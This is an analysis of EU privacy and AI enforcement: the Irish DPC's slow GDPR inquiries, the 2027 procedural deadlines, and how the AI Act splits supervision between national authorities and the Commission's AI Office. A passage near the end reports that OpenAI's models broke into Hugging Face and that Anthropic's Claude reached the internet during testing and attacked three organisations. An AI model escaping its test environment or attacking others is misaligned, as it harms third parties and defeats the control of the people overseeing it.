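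That appeal may delay payment for years, but it does not explain why the inquiry took six years and seven months, because it came afterwards. Disagreement between regulators is not an obvious cause either, since the DPC thanked the other authorities for their cooperation and its announcement mentions no dispute before the Board. The remaining explanations are the DPC's handling of the case, the resources it committed and the lack of any deadline, but the announcement does not say how much each contributed. Sweeney was one of the three commissioners who made the decision. This is some evidence against the fear that her appointment would end large fines, although Google is not her former employer.

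### A year without binding decisions

According to the Board's own figures, national authorities adopted hundreds of final decisions in 2025, and the Board did not have to settle a single dispute under Article 65. This may be because the authorities have become better at resolving their differences early. They reached consensus on the TikTok decision. In a case about a Microsoft user's request for their data, another authority objected to the DPC's draft, and the DPC revised it until everyone accepted it.

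However, the number of disputes cannot show whether the largest cases are progressing. The authorities can object only once they have a draft, and the DPC finished just one large cross-border inquiry in 2025. A year with few contentious drafts would produce few disputes, even if dozens of inquiries were stalled. The figures also don't show whether authorities that did not object agreed with a draft or merely thought an objection was not worth the delay.

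At the May 2026 conference, Dixon, who ran the Irish authority when most of these cases began, called the one-stop-shop "at best a partial success". She credited the dispute procedure with some of the strongest common interpretations of the GDPR, but said that most complaints never go through the European procedure and that national authorities had held on to their own interpretations of the law. The Dutch authority, for example, had long maintained that a purely commercial interest could never count as a legitimate interest. Dixon has a stake in how people judge her record, but the DPC's opponents have made similar criticisms of the system for years.

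At the same event, Herke Kranenborg of the European Commission's legal service, speaking in a personal capacity, supported the idea that the bigger cross-border cases "should go to the European level directly". This would end the dependence on one national regulator, but it would require a European body with its own investigators, and companies could still appeal its decisions.

### Deadlines from 2027

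The EU chose a more modest reform and kept the lead authority. Its legislators agreed on the Procedural Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, in November 2025, and it applies from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases. For straightforward cases, the authorities can use a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit.

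The regulation also requires the lead authority to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues early on, so they can question the scope of an inquiry before the lead authority has spent years on a draft. If the company has already fixed the problem and the complainant does not object, the authority can close the case early. Every country must apply the same test for whether a cross-border complaint is admissible, and both the company and the complainant can comment on preliminary findings.

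In the older cases, the DPC's drafts on LinkedIn and on Facebook's and Instagram's advertising would have missed even the fully extended limit of 27 months. Its WhatsApp and data transfer drafts took about two years each, so they would have met the extended limit but not the normal one.

noyb criticised the reform as too slow and too complicated, and argued that it gives companies a stronger position in the procedure than complainants. The first objection is hard to dismiss, because 27 months is a long time for a complainant to wait for the investigation alone. Dixon welcomed the regulation as a partial correction but pointed out that it covers only cross-border cases and leaves national procedures for all other complaints as they are. It also leaves the Irish rule on court confirmation in place, so a faster decision will not necessarily mean a faster payment. And the DPC will have to meet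 the deadlines with a backlog that was still growing in 2025.

### AI training and agents

In its work on AI, the DPC has relied more on speed and negotiation. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend the use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on public posts complied with the GDPR. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of that year.

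With other companies, the DPC has mostly negotiated changes before a launch. In June 2024, at the DPC's request, Meta paused its plan to train a language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It went ahead in 2025 after giving users more notice and a simpler objection form. LinkedIn reduced the amount of data it would use for training and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. OpenAI showed DPC staff the inner workings of ChatGPT Agent, which can book a table or compare flight prices for a user, and improved its explanations before the European launch in July 2025. The DPC says it has not approved Meta's or LinkedIn's training or found it lawful. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its experience of such work.

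The most far-reaching example came on 4 December 2026. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports that several companies had planned to train AI models on material from private messages that their agents or other personalised tools could read, but promised not to after talks over "recent weeks". The DPC said that training on private communications breaks the GDPR. It was particularly concerned about people who message an agent's user without knowing that the agent can read their messages. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data such as health information, but talks on that were continuing.

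The commitments probably did more for users than a fine in 2033 would have, because the companies made them before the training took place, and it is hard to remove someone's messages from a model already trained on them. One regulator also obtained the commitments for the whole European Economic Area, as the one-stop-shop was meant to allow when it was proposed in 2012.

But the DPC did not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* noted. People cannot tell whether their email or messaging provider made the promise, and journalists and campaigners cannot check whether a particular company keeps it. The DPC advised users to study companies' policies and opt out of AI training, which is harder without knowing which companies had planned to use private messages. The statement is also not a formal decision, so the other authorities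 had no draft to object to. The public has to rely on the DPC to notice and act on any broken promise.

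## How the AI Act divides enforcement and what has happened so far, 2021 to 2026

The companies that promised the DPC not to train on private messages must also comply with the AI Act. That law regulates AI systems, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants, according to the risks they pose. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and which developers build into many products. The GDPR still applies whenever these systems or models handle personal data. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no lead authority. Who enforces it depends mainly on what the product is and who made it, and much less on where the company has its headquarters.

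### From national authorities to the AI Office

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it left enforcement to national authorities and planned a European Artificial Intelligence Board to coordinate them. The Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The final text, published in July 2024, made the Commission the only enforcer of that chapter, acting through its new AI Office. Lawmakers explained in a recital that this would make the best use of expertise at EU level. National authorities remained responsible for supervising most AI systems, although the AI Office could also supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the model it was based on.

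The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted on 8 July 2026, made that last power exclusive. It also extended the power to models and systems from different companies in the same group and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had described the proposal as "further centralisation".

Lawmakers gave their reasons for the AI Office's powers in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They wanted the Commission to supervise AI inside the largest platforms because it already supervises those platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. For systems built on a company's own model, they cited coherence, clarity and the reach of such systems. The recitals on the AI Office's powers do not mention the GDPR's enforcement problems. Leyva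 Ferzuli and Celeste compare the GDPR and the AI Act directly, and those problems may well have influenced the design, but that is an inference.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One stated reason was that member states had been late in setting up their authorities.

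### How a national ban spreads

For most AI systems, the enforcers are market surveillance authorities, national bodies of the kind that check toys and machinery. Each acts on its own market. Suppose that in 2028 the Dutch authority suspects that a program for ranking job applicants breaks the rules. Under Article 79, the case would go as follows:

1. The authority evaluates the program. The Act sets no deadline for this.
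2. If the program breaks the rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the program in the Netherlands and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The Commission and the other countries' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright.

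If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the program on their own markets. If somebody objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the Dutch authority and the company and to rule within six months of the notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the Commission upholds the measure, every country must follow it, and if not, the Netherlands must lift it.

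The order of events is almost the reverse of the GDPR's, since the product can already be off the Dutch market while the authorities are still arguing about it. An evaluation could still take years, but a slow Irish authority cannot hold up a faster Dutch one, because each is free to do its own.

The drawback is that no authority has to take the lead, so each of the 27 may leave an expensive case to another, or several may examine the same product and reach different conclusions. The Commission also settles disputes alone, without a vote like the EDPB's. These arrangements have barely been tested, because most of the rules that national authorities will enforce do not apply until December 2027.

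### The Commission's powers over models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 89 it monitors compliance, and companies that build products on a model can complain to it about the model's provider. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to large-scale risks under Article 90. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), test the model itself (Article 92) and require the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw it (Article 93). Article 94 gives providers procedural rights. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

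The rules had applied to new models for a year by then, but the AI Office had not been able to enforce them. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission may ask for a model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and for any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also tell the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

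A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It receives the documents those findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file. The regulation's articles on opening and closing proceedings set no deadline for the Commission to reach a decision.

### Systems that moved to the AI Office

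The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group provides both the system and the model. National authorities remain responsible for some of these, including AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The second category is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, and those exceptions do not apply to it.

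Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over these systems. It can demand information, enter and seal business premises, and make a company's commitments binding. If a company breaks the rules, the AI Office can order it to comply and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches or 7 per cent for prohibited practices. It can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. The company can respond to preliminary findings and see the file, though not the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities.

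The AI Office must publish its decisions on fines and commitments, including the names of the companies. It therefore could not make a binding deal like the DPC's December 2026 agreement on private messages without naming the companies. Informal promises could still go unpublished.

The Omnibus limits one advantage of having a single enforcer. Under recital 32, the Commission may use information it obtained under the DSA in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Two Commission teams may therefore have to ask the same platform for the same documents.

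A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaching the Act can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it refuses, Article 75 gives other authorities no vote on the matter and has no equivalent of the GDPR's urgency procedure. Anyone may also complain to the AI Office, but the Act does not give complainants the GDPR's right to take an inactive authority to court.

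### A chatbot and a hiring tool

The table covers a hypothetical case. An American company with its EU headquarters in Dublin offers a general-purpose model and its own chatbot. A firm in Milan builds a hiring tool on the model and sells it across Europe, and a Spanish employer uses the tool to rank applicants. The Dublin office is assumed to make the company's decisions about personal data, so the one-stop-shop applies.

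| Product or user | Enforcer under the AI Act | Enforcer under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Commission, through the AI Office | DPC as lead authority, for personal data used in training |
| The company's own chatbot | AI Office | DPC as lead authority |
| The Milan firm's hiring tool | Market surveillance authorities in each country where the firm sells it | Italian data protection authority as lead, for the firm's own processing |
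| The Spanish employer's use of the tool | Spanish market surveillance authority | Spanish data protection authority |

If the company moved its headquarters to Paris, the French data protection authority would take over the DPC's role, but the AI Office would still supervise the model and the chatbot. A company therefore cannot choose who enforces the AI Act for these products by choosing where to put its headquarters.

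Two tools that do the same job could also have different enforcers, depending on who made them. If the Dublin company built an identical hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, because hiring is not among the exceptions. The Spanish employer would answer to the Spanish authority in either case.

The cases may also overlap. If the Milan firm's tool discriminates because of a flaw in the model, a national authority may need technical information that only the Dublin company has. If the authority cannot get that information, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75, and the Office must obtain it and supply it within 30 days. The AI Office might then open its own case about the model, and the DPC might open another about the training data.

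### Few staff and late appointments

When the AI Office began enforcement, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The DPC has far more staff, but it also handles thousands of individual complaints, so the two staffing levels are not directly comparable.

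The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum. The AI Office may appoint outside experts, borrow staff from national authorities if they agree, and charge companies that break the rules on AI systems for the full cost of its work. These options help, but it will still need enough permanent staff to run several large cases at once against companies with far more engineers and lawyers.

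National preparations were late too. Each country had to designate its authorities, including a single point of contact, by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay could also weaken the check on the AI Office, because a national authority's request under Article 75 goes through the contact point.

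In September 2025, ahead of the slowest member states, the Irish government designated 15 authorities under the Act, including the DPC, the Central Bank and the media regulator, and planned a central office to coordinate them. Specialists may understand their own sectors better than a general AI regulator would. But when a product crosses sectors, several Irish bodies could still have to work out which of them is responsible, and a company may not know which one to contact.

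The procedure for the AI Office's new powers over systems was also incomplete. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules on access to the file and limitation periods, separate from the July rules on models. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each of six investigative steps would restart that period under the draft, up to a limit of ten years. This would stop a company from escaping a fine by dragging out the case, but it would also reduce the pressure on the AI Office to finish. Consultation closed on 9 November. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year but had apparently not done so by early December.

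### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this is a view from the companies' side.

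In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who helped get the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the same report.

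In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but in early December the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had apparently not opened formal proceedings against any model provider.

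The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks from the models' development as well as their use. The Commission's position is stronger if the model involved was already on the market. For an unreleased model, it would have to argue that the Article 55 duty covers the company's internal work despite the exemption.

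Five months from an incident to a possible formal case is fairly quick. But the DPC's LinkedIn inquiry also started quickly, so a fast start is weak evidence about how long the case will take.

### Political pressure and long appeals

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest AI companies are based. If the Commission wants a trade deal, it may be tempted to delay a fine, and no other authority can act under the AI Act on the systems and models under the Commission's exclusive control. Data protection authorities, by contrast, must be independent of their governments.

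The DSA case against X gives some idea of how this works. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. US Vice President JD Vance attacked the fine before the Commission announced it. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation, into sexualised images produced by X's Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). So political pressure did not stop enforcement, although it may have affected the timing or the amount. The first decision left the more sensitive questions about illegal content and disinformation unresolved.

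National regulators also face pressure, because a country that relies on a few technology companies for jobs and tax revenue may have more to lose from a confrontation with them than the EU as a whole. Civil society groups evidently do not take the Commission's resolve for granted either, since in November they urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

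A central enforcer is not always fast either. The Commission opened its competition case over Google's Android operating system in April 2015 and fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018. The General Court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and Google lost its final appeal in July 2026. The investigation took a little over three years and the litigation took eight. An AI model from 2015 would have been obsolete by the end of such a case.

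The delay did less damage than it might have in Ireland, because an appeal to the EU courts does not suspend a Commission decision unless the judges order it. A company that appeals against a fine must also pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Google changed its Android licensing terms in Europe in October 2018, three months after the decision. The same courts will review the AI Office's fines, and the AI Office will not need a national court to confirm them first. But the AI Act has no precedents, unlike competition law, which had decades of them by 2018, so the first companies to face a fine will have many basic questions to litigate.
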